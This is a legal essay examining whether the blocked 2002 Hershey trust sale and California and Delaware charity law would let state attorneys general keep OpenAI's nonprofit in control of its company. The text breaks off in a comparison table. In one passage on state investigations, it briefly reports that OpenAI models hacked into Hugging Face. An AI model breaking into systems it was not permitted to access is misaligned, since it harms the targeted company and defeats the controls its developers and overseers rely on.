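# What blocked sales of charity-controlled companies imply for nonprofit control of AI labs

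## The argument from Hershey to AI companies

Charities control some American companies. The best known is the Hershey Company, the chocolate maker in Hershey, Pennsylvania. Its founder, Milton Hershey, and his wife Catherine endowed a school for orphans in 1909. In 1918, after her death, he gave the school's trust most of his fortune, including the controlling shares in the chocolate business. In July 2002 the trustees invited bids for those shares. The trial judge found that their only stated reason was to diversify the trust's investments (the findings are attached to the appeal court's opinion, Colins's *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*, 2002). Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and argued that a sale would harm the company's workers and the town around the factory. The judge barred the trustees from committing to any sale while the case was pending, and they dropped the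 idea within two weeks.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said its founders chose a public charity because they believed it was the most effective way to pursue that mission. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which it controlled, to help pay for the research. OpenAI later planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that plan in May 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware took an interest, and in October 2025 they let a revised plan go ahead with the nonprofit still in control. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") and the for-profit is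 OpenAI Group PBC. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which excerpts a New York Times report, gives the value of the Foundation's stake at the end of 2025.

The anthropologist Peter Kurie, in *From Chocolate to ChatGPT*, calls Hershey a clear precedent for OpenAI's arrangement, and a Financial Times article that Jones quotes at length in *Enterprise Foundations* treats Hershey as the closest American analogue. One could argue from this that if Pennsylvania could keep a charity in control of a chocolate company, California and Delaware can keep one in control of a company that builds some of the world's most capable AI.

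Both states are still pursuing OpenAI. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice served an investigative subpoena in November 2026, after OpenAI models had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Two weeks later California sued, alleging that OpenAI had tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair business practices. A state could bring those claims against a company with no connection to a charity, whereas the power that Pennsylvania used against the Hershey trustees exists only where there is a charity to supervise.

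### Charities and the officials who supervise them

American charities mostly take one of two legal forms. One is the charitable trust, in which trustees hold property for a charitable purpose under the donor's written terms. Milton Hershey's deed of trust names the trustee, places the school in Derry Township, gives preference to children born in three nearby counties and forbids spending the principal on the school's running costs.

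A nonprofit corporation has no owners. A board runs it for the purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Carlson and Calder (2018) explain in *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets*, a chapter for the National Association of Attorneys General, that such a corporation may pay reasonable salaries but may not issue stock, pay dividends or distribute profits to the people in charge. OpenAI's nonprofit is a corporation of this kind. Its certificate, which ProMarket quotes, states its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research.

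A charity's purpose is the public good it must legally pursue, and its beneficiaries are the people it exists to help. The Hershey trust's beneficiaries are the children at the school, so one could list them, but OpenAI's certificate specifies no group smaller than humanity.

This affects who can sue. When the directors of an ordinary company misbehave, shareholders lose money and some of them go to court. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are often too many, too young or too vaguely defined to sue. English courts began enforcing charitable trusts in the fifteenth century, and the Crown's attorney general gradually became the main guardian of charitable property. American states inherited this arrangement, and lawyers still call the power behind it *parens patriae*, the state as parent of the country. Carlson and Calder write that in most states only the attorney general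 has standing to sue over the misuse of charitable funds.

Courts can be strict about excluding everyone else. An appeal court allowed the Hershey school's alumni association to challenge the school's decisions in court, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Alumni Denied Right to Challenge School* (2007) reported. Attorneys general from several other states had filed briefs against the alumni. So if the attorney general doesn't act, a bad decision by a charity's board may face no legal challenge.

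An attorney general can investigate a charity and ask a court to stop acts that fall outside its purpose, remove directors or even dissolve the organisation. Many state statutes also require a nonprofit corporation to give notice before it sells significant assets. But the duty to supervise a charity does not include a right to direct its day-to-day affairs, according to a standard description that Carlson and Calder quote. The law also allows directors to make mistakes if they act with ordinary prudence and reasonably believe they are serving the corporation's interests. An attorney general who thinks a board is making a mistake therefore needs something more to intervene, such as a breach of duty or a departure from the charity's purpose. The main dispute in the Hershey litigation was over how much more is needed.

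### How a charity loses control

Control here means the power to choose a company's directors. It need not match equity, which is a share in the company's value. In 2002 the Hershey trust had 77 percent of the votes with 31 percent of the common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. Kurie puts today's figures at roughly 80 percent of the votes and 28 percent of the stock.

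The gap is wider at OpenAI. The Foundation has about 26 percent of the equity, but its control comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, an analysis by critics of the restructuring, finds that the Foundation's board has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and a non-exclusive right to remove them. The $167 billion on the Foundation's books is a poor guide to its power, because the Foundation could keep all of it and have no say over the company.

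A charity can lose control of a company in four ways, some of which are much easier for a state to foresee than others.

A sale is the simplest way for a charity to give up control of a company. The charity transfers its shares to a buyer for money, as the Hershey trustees intended to do. A sale has a price and a closing date, so an attorney general can ask a court to stop a specific transaction. The attorney general also has reason to act quickly, because a completed sale is very hard to undo, which the trial judge in the Hershey case compared to putting a broken egg back together.

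In a conversion, the enterprise changes its legal form or rewrites its governing documents, and the charity receives cash or shares in place of its power over the board. Hospitals are the usual example, and attorneys general have a lot of experience with them. Carlson and Calder list healthcare conversions among the five areas where attorneys general mainly exercise their authority over charities. OpenAI's first plan was also for a conversion.

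A charity can also lose its majority through dilution, without selling any shares. Suppose it holds 51 of a company's 100 voting shares, and the company sells 20 new ones to investors. The charity still owns its 51 shares, but it now has 51 votes out of 120, or 42.5 percent. Special voting stock guards against this loss of control because the right to appoint directors no longer depends on a percentage, but it does not protect the charity's share of the equity. The same issue of new shares would cut a 26 percent stake to under 22 percent.

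Special voting stock also carries the risk that the charity will give up its special rights. The Foundation might agree to cancel the Class N stock or weaken its terms without transferring any shares, and its stake might keep its full value. Kurie observes that at both Hershey and OpenAI, control lasts only as long as the charity's leaders choose to keep it. At OpenAI, most of those leaders also sit on the company's board.

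The Hershey case concerned only a sale. OpenAI has already come close to a conversion, and with a public share offering ahead, the more likely threats are that the nonprofit's control will be diluted or given up. Anyone who relies on the precedent has to extend it to kinds of transactions that the Pennsylvania courts did not consider.

### Why charity-controlled companies are rare

In northern Europe, foundations control some very large companies, including the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Congress made such control expensive in the United States in 1969. The rules, now in *Internal Revenue Code § 4943*, apply to private foundations. According to IRS guidance, the law presumes that most charities are private foundations unless they show otherwise.

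A private foundation may hold up to 20 percent of a company's voting stock, minus whatever the foundation's insiders hold. The limit rises to 35 percent if outsiders have effective control of the company. The foundation owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of any holding above the limit for each year in the taxable period. If it still has the excess when that period closes, it owes a further tax of 200 percent of that value, which effectively forces it to sell.

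The exceptions are narrow. Since 2018, a foundation may keep a company if it owns all the voting stock, did not buy its stake and receives all the profits, among other conditions. Hershey and OpenAI cannot use this exception because both have outside investors. A 2006 amendment exempts certain charities set up to support other charities, if they were already holding a business for a community's benefit at a state attorney general's direction. So Congress has at least considered that a state official might want a charity to stay in control.

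The Hershey trust seems able to keep about 80 percent of the votes because it and the school file as one organisation, which is classified as a school. Schools are public charities, so the 20 percent limit does not apply to them. IRS data on the lookup page *Milton Hershey School & School Trust* classify the organisation under the tax code's heading for schools, and ProPublica's *Milton Hershey School & School Trust* shows that its 2024 tax filing reports the same. Kurie writes that the trust was "grandfathered in" because it is a charitable trust rather than a private foundation, but that explanation does not fit the statute. A trust can be a private foundation, and the clause for holdings that predate the 1969 law gave foundations only 10 to 20 years of grace, after which a foundation and its insiders together could keep at most 50 percent of the votes.

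OpenAI runs no school, and its status is less obvious. After the 2025 restructuring, some commentators thought the Foundation had become a private foundation. Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity, and the New York Times report also describes it as not private.

If the Foundation lost that status, all of its 26 percent counted as voting stock and insiders held none, it would be six percentage points over the limit. Its equity was worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, excluding certain rights to further shares. At that value, the six points come to about $32 billion, and the 10 percent tax would be about $3.2 billion a year after any grace period. A state that insisted on continued control would then be requiring something that federal tax law heavily penalises.

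### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument from Hershey to OpenAI looks like this:

1. A state could stop Hershey's charity from giving up control of its company.
2. The same power reaches the nonprofit that controls an AI company.
3. Keeping control serves the charity's purpose.
4. The state speaks for the public concerned.
5. Control can last while the company raises the capital it needs.

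Therefore the state can, and should, keep the nonprofit in control.

The following sections test each premise separately. The "can" and "should" in the conclusion need different support. "Can" concerns legal authority, which depends on the first two premises and on the attorney general's standing to represent the public. Court decisions, statutes and signed agreements can settle it. "Should" depends on whether control does any good and whether it can survive the company's need for money, which no court decision settles. A state may have the legal authority to block a deal that would have left people better off. A share-price study that Jones quotes makes this criticism of the blocked Hershey sale and estimates that it lost shareholders roughly $2.7 billion. A restructuring might also be bad for humanity but outside any attorney general's authority to block.

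The argument depends more on its third premise than on its first. The first is based on a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are until a case is decided, and the appeal court upheld it without ruling on the attorney general's underlying authority. But the conclusion could hold without that premise, because a state might get the same power from a statute or from the agreements that OpenAI made in 2025. The third premise has no such substitute, because if control does nothing for the charity's purpose, an attorney general whose job is to protect that purpose has no good reason to insist that the charity keep control.

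OpenAI may well be the stronger case on that third premise. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business*, a law-journal article whose abstract Jones reproduces, separates companies that a charity controls for their income from companies that it controls to govern how they behave. Hershey is the first kind, because the school needs money and dividends from another company would pay for the children's food and teaching just as well. OpenAI is supposed to be the second kind, because the charity's purpose concerns the product itself and money is a poor substitute for a say in how the company builds it. This holds only if the Foundation uses that say.

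The fourth premise looks weaker for OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general set out to protect people who lived largely in and around one town in his own state. OpenAI's purpose covers everyone on earth, but the officials who enforce it answer to California and Delaware. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to remain in California among the things the state won. That commitment is good for Californians but has no obvious benefit for anyone else.

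The Hershey trust has stayed in control since the chocolate company sold shares to the public in 1927. But OpenAI hopes to raise at least $60 billion in capital in its first public offering alone, according to Jones.

The argument also applies only to AI companies that a charity controls. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that helps shape its board, but Kurie notes that this does not give a single charity direct control. The public benefit corporation form requires directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests, but it does not replace charity control, because on Kurie's account shareholders and market pressure enforce such commitments and the state has no comparable role. At OpenAI, the attorneys general can use their power over charities to influence the company through the Foundation, and they would lose most of that influence if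 the Foundation gave up control.

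## What the Hershey case decided

No court ever ruled that Hershey's charitable trust had to keep its shares in the company, although the argument's first premise is that a state could stop the trust from giving up control. Pennsylvania's attorney general sued, but the trustees called off the sale themselves while a temporary order was in force. The trust kept its shares, and the judge closed the case without deciding it. The legislature passed a law on such sales that autumn, and that law is a better guide to what Pennsylvania can do today than the court opinions.

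### The plan to sell

In 2002 the trust held a far larger share of Hershey's votes than of its equity because the company has two classes of stock with different voting power. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff 2008), the study that put shareholders' losses from the blocked sale at $2.7 billion, reports that Hershey shares made up 57 percent of the trust's $5.8 billion in assets. A fund with that much in one stock takes a risk that it could avoid by diversifying, and the market does not pay investors extra for taking it. The trustees could also expect a sale to bring a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for shares that bring power over the company.

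*The Hershey Power Play*, an autumn 2002 article for trust lawyers, describes a December 2001 meeting between the trust's board and a deputy attorney general who was investigating alleged conflicts of interest at the trust. According to Klick and Sitkoff, the Wall Street Journal's sources said the attorney general's office had urged the board to diversify without advocating a sale of the company. An owner with 77 percent of the votes can sell some shares and still have a majority, so the office could consistently support diversification and oppose a sale of control. But in March 2002 the board voted 15 to 2 to explore selling control, and the Journal broke the story on 25 July.

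The attorney general, D. Michael Fisher, was running for governor. On 12 August he filed a petition in the Orphans' Court, the division of Pennsylvania's county courts that handles trusts and estates. He asked the court to make the trustees show why a sale should not require the court's approval. On 23 August he asked for an injunction, because the final bids were due in mid-September and the trustees might sign a contract within a day or two of receiving them.

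Fisher did not dispute the trustees' power to sell. The deed of trust lets them sell any securities the trust holds, and it does not mention the chocolate company. In his appeal brief, Fisher conceded that it would be "desirable" for the trust to diversify, but argued that nothing required it to do so within days or weeks.

### The injunction

Judge Warren Morgan of the Orphans' Court heard the evidence on 3 September, issued the injunction the next day and gave his reasons on 10 September. Colins, writing for the appeal court, set out what a person asking for a preliminary injunction must show:

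1. The injunction is necessary to prevent immediate and irreparable harm that damages could not make good.
2. Refusing it would do more injury than granting it.
3. It restores the situation that existed just before the alleged wrong.
4. The wrong is manifest, and the injunction is a reasonable way to stop it.
5. The applicant has a clear right to relief, which means that they are likely to win the case.

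Morgan relied mostly on Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, for evidence of harm. Zimmerman expected a buyer to cut jobs and close duplicate plants, and he suspected that the cuts would start with the main Hershey factory, which was nearly a hundred years old. Morgan concluded that a sale threatened the company's employees and the community of Derry Township. He did not require Fisher to prove that the harm was certain.

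Morgan made no finding that a sale would hurt the school's children. He thought the school had so much money that the sale was unnecessary. Three years earlier, the trust's officers had asked him for permission to spend some of its accumulated income, about $750 million, on a research institute, and had told him that the fund was more than the school would ever need. Morgan used those statements against them and called the proposed sale "excessive and unnecessary" for the trust's foreseeable needs.

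The trustees claimed they had a duty to diversify, but Morgan pointed out that Pennsylvania's statutory duty dates from 1999 and exempts trusts that already existed. Klick and Sitkoff answer that trustees of older trusts still have a general duty of prudence, which usually requires diversification.

Morgan also asked whether a premium now was a fair exchange for permanent control, and why the trust could not sell some shares and keep its majority. He noted that Milton Hershey had left the controlling shares in the trust from 1918 until his death in 1945, and that the school, the town and the company depended on one another. Perhaps the founder had wanted the trust to keep control, an issue Morgan raised for a fuller hearing. But Harvey Dale, a critic of the state's intervention, writes in *Prudence Perverted* (2006) that Hershey signed an option in 1929 for his bankers to buy a large part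 of the trust's stock, and that the deal failed only because the stock market crashed. No court ever weighed that history against Morgan's reading of the founder's wishes.

The hardest legal question was whether an attorney general may protect people whom a charity does not exist to help. The trustees argued that they owed duties only to the school. They cited the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, under which trustees must not let a third person's interests guide them. Morgan replied that this rule does not let trustees ignore the harm they do to others. He knew of no case in which a court had applied it against an attorney general acting for the public. That was true, but he also cited no case in which an attorney general had stopped a lawful sale to protect a town.

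Morgan's own theory was that the general public is the beneficiary of every charitable trust. He therefore concluded that the attorney general may inquire whether trustees are using a power against the public interest, even if the deed gives them that power. The attorney general must look after the named beneficiaries and has an "added responsibility" to make sure their interests are compatible with the public's. Morgan did not explain what should happen when the two conflict. He wrote that the attorney general could investigate the consequences of the sale and take whatever action they warranted, which left open whether the attorney general could block the sale permanently.

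Morgan held that the case met the fifth requirement, a clear right to relief, because it raised "substantial legal questions" that a court would have to resolve. That is easier to show than that Fisher would probably win, which Morgan never found. The order was limited, because bidding could continue while it was in force.

### The appeal and the dissent

The trustees appealed on 5 September, and the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times reported that legal experts expected them to succeed. While the appeal was pending, the chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion and promised to keep the local factories open. Nestlé and Cadbury made a joint offer of $10.5 billion. On 17 September the trustees met for about ten hours, under heavy pressure from the town and the attorney general, and voted 10 to 7 to reject both bids and end the auction.

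The Commonwealth Court, one of Pennsylvania's two intermediate appeal courts, upheld the injunction the next day by four votes to one. The trustees had argued that an attorney general has no authority to prevent a lawful sale in the name of protecting the public. Colins called this question important but "not the focus of our review", because an appeal court had only to check whether the trial judge had any "apparently reasonable grounds" for his order. The court found such grounds because a completed sale would be irreversible and would end the case before a judge had decided it. It told Morgan to rule on the merits within 30 days.

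The appeal court therefore tested the attorney general's theory very lightly. Morgan had asked whether the legal questions were substantial, and the Commonwealth Court asked whether it was reasonable for him to grant an injunction on that basis, so the attorney general could win at both stages even if his theory was wrong.

Judge Pellegrini dissented and wanted to settle the law first. He agreed that Morgan's decision was reasonable, but wrote that an injunction must also be lawful and that nothing in Pennsylvania's code made the attorney general a co-trustee. In his view, an attorney general acting for the public must tie his concern to the founder's expressed wishes.

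He then examined the three Pennsylvania Supreme Court cases behind Morgan's theory and found that none supported it. In *Pruner's Estate* (1957), for example, a donor had left property in trust for an orphans' home, or for his niece if the plan could not be carried out. The niece's heirs tried to end the trust without bringing the attorney general into the case. The court held that he had to be a party because he represented the public. Pellegrini took "the public" to mean the children the home was supposed to help. *The Hershey Power Play* similarly reads the case as establishing that the attorney general must take part in lawsuits about charities, but not as addressing which interests he may defend.

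Pellegrini also objected that the attorney general should have waited until the trustees had an agreement, because nobody can judge the effects of a sale before knowing its terms. Wrigley's promise to keep the factories open partly supports this objection, since the injunction rested on a prediction that a buyer would close plants. No court heard evidence on whether the promise was reliable. Keeping the trust in control did not guarantee the jobs either. Klick and Sitkoff point out that the company announced its own layoffs and plant closings in 2007.

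Pellegrini, who dissented, would still have let the attorney general challenge a finished agreement that violated the terms of the trust. He disagreed with Morgan about whether the attorney general could also protect the workers and the town.

### How the case ended

The hearing on the merits never took place. About a week after the vote, the chair of the trust's board promised in writing that the trust would not sell its controlling interest without notifying the attorney general and getting approval from the Orphans' Court. On 16 October Morgan dissolved the injunction and dismissed Fisher's petition as moot, because no live dispute remained. He ordered the trustees to give the attorney general prompt written notice if they ever again intended to sell control.

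Morgan also complained that the 17-member board was too large and that too many members lived far from the school. The following month Fisher announced that ten board members would step down, including all seven who had voted to continue with the sale. Fisher changed the board and kept the company under the trust's control without winning a final judgment.

The courts accepted that the attorney general could bring the case and that a threat to workers and a town could justify a temporary freeze on the sale. The auction ended two weeks into the six-week freeze. The case never went to trial, and no judge decided whether the sale would have breached the trustees' duties or whether a charity must keep a company it controls.

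### The case as a precedent

Even in Pennsylvania, the decision is weak authority for a power to keep a charity in control. The broadest statements in the attorney general's favour come from Morgan, the trial judge, at a preliminary stage. The Commonwealth Court attached Morgan's opinion to its own, so his statements are easy to mistake for those of the higher court. Dale, for example, quotes Morgan's finding of harm to the town as the Commonwealth Court's. Later Pennsylvania courts have used the decision for more modest purposes. In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2012) and *Commonwealth v. Monsanto* (2021), for example, the Commonwealth Court cited Colins for a definition of *parens patriae*.

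The Commonwealth Court returned to the question in a later lawsuit by the school's alumni. It observed that Pennsylvania's attorney general, unlike those of other states, claimed the power to oppose what might be best for a trust. It also warned that he could face a conflict of interest if a decision helped the community but undermined the trust's work for orphans. The state's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2006 because the alumni had no standing to sue, so the warning does not settle the matter either.

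Courts in Delaware and California do not have to follow a Pennsylvania decision. They may adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive, but the appeal court gave none on the main question. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, has taken a position closer to the trustees'. Klick and Sitkoff quote an example modelled on Hershey from a 2007 draft of the Institute's principles for nonprofits. In the example, the school's board may sell and diversify because keeping control of the company for the town's benefit is not part of the school's charitable purpose. The answer might be different for a charity whose purpose depends on control.

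Many critics object to the attorney general's whole approach. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust*, an essay by the lawyer E. Daniel Larkin, argues that an attorney general may intervene only if trustees depart from the trust's terms or break state law. Larkin writes that Fisher alleged neither. Morgan, however, read the petition as broad enough to raise the question of whether the trustees had abused their discretion. Intervention would have fit the traditional rule if a court had found such an abuse.

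The law professor Mark Sidel also criticised the state's conduct, but he concluded that the process had "worked reasonably well". He thought public pressure had helped inform the attorney general's view of the public interest. Dale calls the same process unprincipled. If an attorney general can weigh a charity's beneficiaries against "the community" without saying how, honest trustees cannot predict what he will allow, and a self-interested official can choose whichever side wins him votes. Sidel mainly defends the outcome, while Dale's legal objection is strong because Morgan offered no rule for weighing the two.

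A state can still cite the case for the narrower claim that a court may pause an irreversible transaction long enough to examine it. A pause may be all an attorney general needs, because buyers have deadlines and boards can back out. Such orders are also hard to overturn in Pennsylvania. Justice Donohue (2025), dissenting in a Pennsylvania Supreme Court case, describes the majority's standard for reviewing a preliminary injunction as "highly deferential". An attorney general who persuades one trial judge might therefore stop a deal without proving his legal theory.

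### The statute

On 6 November 2002 Pennsylvania's governor signed an amendment to the state's prudent investor law, which governs how trustees manage investments. Fisher's office had been drafting the proposal since August. Dale reports that it passed the state senate with one vote against and no recorded debate. In the house, a representative asked whether the bill was a special law for Hershey, which he said would violate the state constitution. He sought a public hearing but did not get one.

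Accounts of this law conflict, partly because the legislature rewrote it in 2004. Dale wrote after the change, as did Klick and Sitkoff, but all three describe the original version, which was much harder on trustees. The table compares the version they quote with the amended text in Justia's *Prudent investor rule* (2021).

| | As passed in 2002 | As amended in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The trustees | The attorney general |
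| Standard of proof | Clear and convincing evidence | Preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) |
| What they must prove | The sale is necessary to keep the company viable and prevent a significant loss of trust assets, or to avoid harm to the charitable purpose | The sale is unnecessary for the company's future viability, and the court must stop it to prevent a breach of the trustees' investment duties or harm to the charitable purpose |

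The law covers very few trusts. Most of the trust's beneficiaries must be at a principal location in Pennsylvania, and the trust must hold a majority of the votes for the directors of a publicly traded company through a stake it received from its founder. The Hershey trust meets these conditions, but the OpenAI Foundation does not, if only because it is a corporation rather than a trust and its beneficiaries are all of humanity.

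A trust that the law covers must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before it completes any sale, merger or other transaction that would end its voting control. The trust must also have the company give its Pennsylvania employees at least 30 days' notice. The attorney general has 30 days after receiving notice to go to court. If the trustees notified him on 1 March, for example, he would have until 31 March to sue. If he did nothing, they could close the deal on 30 April.

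If the attorney general sues in time, the trustees can no longer close the sale when the 60 days run out. This gives the state a significant advantage it lacked in 2002, when Fisher needed an injunction to be sure of a delay. But the attorney general has no veto, because he still has to prove his case and only a court can block the sale permanently.

The trustees do not have to prove a special reason for selling. The attorney general loses if the company needs the deal to remain viable, however much the town might suffer. He also loses unless he shows a breach of the trustees' investment duties or harm to the charity's purpose. When the court approves a sale in such a case, it must ensure that certain state protections for severance pay and labour contracts apply to the company.

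The 2002 law expanded the list of factors that trustees must consider, where relevant, when they invest. The list now includes an asset's economic impact, as a principal business, on the community where the charity's beneficiary is located, which in this case is the town of Hershey. This protects a much smaller group than Morgan's "general public", and it only requires trustees to consider that group. On this wording, trustees who took the town's interests seriously and decided to sell anyway might well have complied.

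The law also makes it easier to diversify without losing control. Trustees are not liable for selling shares they do not need for their majority if the sale was commercially reasonable, they reasonably believed that the law allowed it, and they received no control premium. The trust could have sold such shares in 2002, and Morgan had asked why it did not.

### What the statute suggests about the earlier law

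A legislature can pass a statute to create a power or to remove doubt about an existing one. Pennsylvania's statute could have been meant to remove doubt, because it gives the attorney general the right to seek review in addition to any other power he has. On the day Fisher asked for the injunction, before any judge had ruled on it, his office announced that it was drafting the bill. The timing might mean that he doubted his case, but a careful lawyer could also have wanted the statute as a precaution.

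The content of the law is better evidence. Trustees ordinarily must not buy or sell property to benefit outsiders. The new law required them to consider a group of outsiders, so it changed the trustees' duties as well as the attorney general's means of enforcing them. *The Hershey Power Play* notes that Pennsylvania already had a weaker provision for nonprofit corporations, whose directors "may consider" the communities where they operate. The code for charitable trusts had no equivalent, so Fisher's claim to protect the town probably had no secure legal basis when he went to court.

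The attorney general's power to protect a charity's purpose had a much firmer legal basis. His office's 1997 procedure for reviewing sales of nonprofit hospitals required 90 days' notice and covered how a sale would affect the local community. But the review was about access to health care, which was the purpose of those charities. The Hershey statute keeps this traditional basis for the attorney general to act alongside the new one, and Pellegrini accepted a version of the traditional one in his dissent.

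Sidel thought no other state had adopted a position like the one in Pennsylvania's 2002 law. An attorney general elsewhere who wanted to protect the public at large would have to rely on Morgan's theory, which no appeals court has endorsed. Relying on the charity's purpose would be safer, but would require showing that giving up control would damage that purpose. Fisher never had to show this about the Hershey school.

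## Whether state charity law reaches AI companies

The second premise is that the power Pennsylvania used against Hershey's trustees also applies to a nonprofit that controls an AI company. This is largely true for OpenAI. A California court has ruled that a nonprofit corporation could not abandon its main purpose, which goes further than any Pennsylvania court's decision about Hershey. But a corporation's board has more freedom than trustees do, and the officials who most firmly refused similar deals relied on statutes that required their approval. Those statutes cover health care and insurance. An attorney general's power over charities probably doesn't apply to Anthropic, because the trust that chooses most of its board doesn't appear to be a charity.

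### How a nonprofit corporation differs from a trust

If a donor's terms become impossible or impractical to carry out, trustees usually need a court's permission to depart from them. The court then looks for a new use for the gift that is close to the original one, under a doctrine called cy pres.

The board of a nonprofit corporation can usually change the corporation's purpose without a judge's approval. Section 242 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a corporation without stock do this by a majority vote of its governing body, unless its certificate of incorporation sets a stricter requirement.

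Delaware's courts also treat charity directors more like business directors than like trustees. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a dispute over a family foundation's stock dealings, the state's Supreme Court applied corporate standards to the foundation's directors and declined to second-guess the wisdom of valid decisions. But it also said that a charity's directors have a special duty to advance its goals, and that an action posing a "palpable, identifiable threat" to those goals would be outside the corporation's powers. Delaware's attorney general could use that passage against a board that gave up control of OpenAI, but she would have to prove the threat, and a board with a reasonable plan for the proceeds would have a defense.

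California is stricter about the assets a charity already has. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), the state's Court of Appeal repeated an older rule that a corporation with solely charitable purposes holds all its assets in a charitable trust, even if the donors attached no conditions. The corporation's founding document therefore serves partly as a deed of trust. The board may be able to change the purpose stated in that document but still not be free to use assets it already held for the new purpose.

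California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a medical college in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964). The college had taught osteopathy, a branch of medicine with a special emphasis on muscles and bones, since 1914. In 1961 its trustees decided to remove "osteopathic" from its stated purposes and turn it into a conventional medical school, and some of the trustees sued the others. The court held that, if the allegations of the trustees who sued were true, a court could stop the change as a breach of charitable trust. They did not have to show that conventional medicine was a worse use of the money. Like the Hershey injunction, the ruling came before a trial, but this court did decide the legal question the case raised.

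### The hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital, a nonprofit corporation, had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a company of "hospital entrepreneurs" for 25 years, with options for 20 more, at a minimum rent that would rise to $1 million a year. The board planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics that would treat poor people for free. California's attorney general objected that the corporation existed to run a hospital, and everyone agreed that an outpatient clinic was not a hospital. The trial court approved the lease, but the appeal court reversed.

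Kaus assumed that the clinics would be a good use of charitable funds, but held that this made no difference. The corporation could add other activities to its primary purpose but could not abandon that purpose for them. He inferred the primary purpose from the corporation's name, its articles, its 44 years of running a hospital, and what it had told the tax authorities and prospective donors. The board could keep the assets only if it kept running a hospital. If it stopped, it had to hand them to the successors named in the articles.

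The court also refused to defer to the board over a payment to people close to the charity. The nuns' order behind the hospital had claimed $16 million for its members' past work, although the hospital had already paid everything the order asked for when the work was done. The board settled the claim by promising pensions to every sister over 70, whether or not she had worked at Queen of Angels. The trial judge found that neither side had a reasonable basis for thinking the claim valid, and the appeal court agreed that the settlement was invalid.

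This case is a much better precedent than Hershey for holding a charity to its purpose. The appeal court ruled on the merits, the parties agreed on the facts, and the decision comes from one of the two states that supervise OpenAI. The charity was also a corporation, so nobody can dismiss the case as trust law.

How much it helps a state depends on the OpenAI Foundation's primary purpose. If that purpose requires the charity to build AGI or oversee how it is built, then giving up control would be like closing the hospital. As evidence of such a purpose, an attorney general could cite what OpenAI has told donors, tax authorities and the public since 2015. The word "ensuring" in the certificate also helps, because a charity can ensure little about AGI if it has no say in how AGI is built.

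But the certificate mentions funding AI research as well as conducting it. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Foundation would still serve its purpose if it sold its control and gave the money to safety researchers. The hospital's board could not make a similar argument, because the hospital's articles never mentioned clinics. I find the attorney general's reading more natural only if control gives the Foundation real influence over the technology, and a court would probably want evidence of that.

 

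### Two states with authority over one charity

Delaware has authority because it created the corporation. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to disputes about directors' duties, so Delaware's standards govern the Foundation's board. Section 284 of the General Corporation Law allows the attorney general to ask the Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate cases, to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. That would be a drastic way to protect a charity. It is more practical for the attorney general to sue over a particular decision, using the common-law power to supervise charities.

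Section 257 of Delaware's corporation law also does not authorise a charitable corporation without stock to merge into a stock corporation if the merger would harm its charitable status. This would prevent the Foundation from merging into the company, but the Foundation could still lose control of the company while remaining a charity.

California has authority over OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. Section 12598 of California's Government Code gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in the state and protecting charities' assets. Under section 12582.1, the charities he supervises include corporations from other states that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes, so OpenAI's Delaware charter does not exempt it from his supervision.

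Delaware and California law could lead to different results. OpenAI might argue that Delaware's more lenient standard decides whether its directors did anything wrong, even in a California court. California could reply that the *Queen of Angels* rule applies because the dispute is about charitable property in the state. Neither state had to test these arguments in 2025, because both accepted the same restructuring.

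The case of the health insurer CareFirst suggests what can happen when several jurisdictions supervise parts of one enterprise. CareFirst owned Blue Cross plans in Maryland, Delaware and the District of Columbia, and in 2001 it agreed to sell itself to a commercial insurer. A legal opinion addressed to Maryland's insurance commissioner, reproduced by Cetient, concluded that he could review even the part of the deal that concerned the District's plan. Delaware's commissioner ordered the Delaware plan to separate from its parent, and her successor upheld the order in 2006 (American Medical News, 2006). Approval from one state would not necessarily have protected the deal in another. The same is true of OpenAI, because either attorney general could go to court alone.

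### Regulators who refused health insurers' deals

In the early 2000s, several Blue Cross health plans tried to become commercial companies or sell themselves to one. Regulators in Maryland, Washington and Kansas refused to allow it, and their decisions stood. The table compares these cases with Hershey and Queen of Angels.

| Case | Legal basis for stopping the deal | Approval required first? | Outcome |
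|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey, Pennsylvania (2002) | Attorney general's supervisory power | No | Temporary injunction; trustees dropped the sale |
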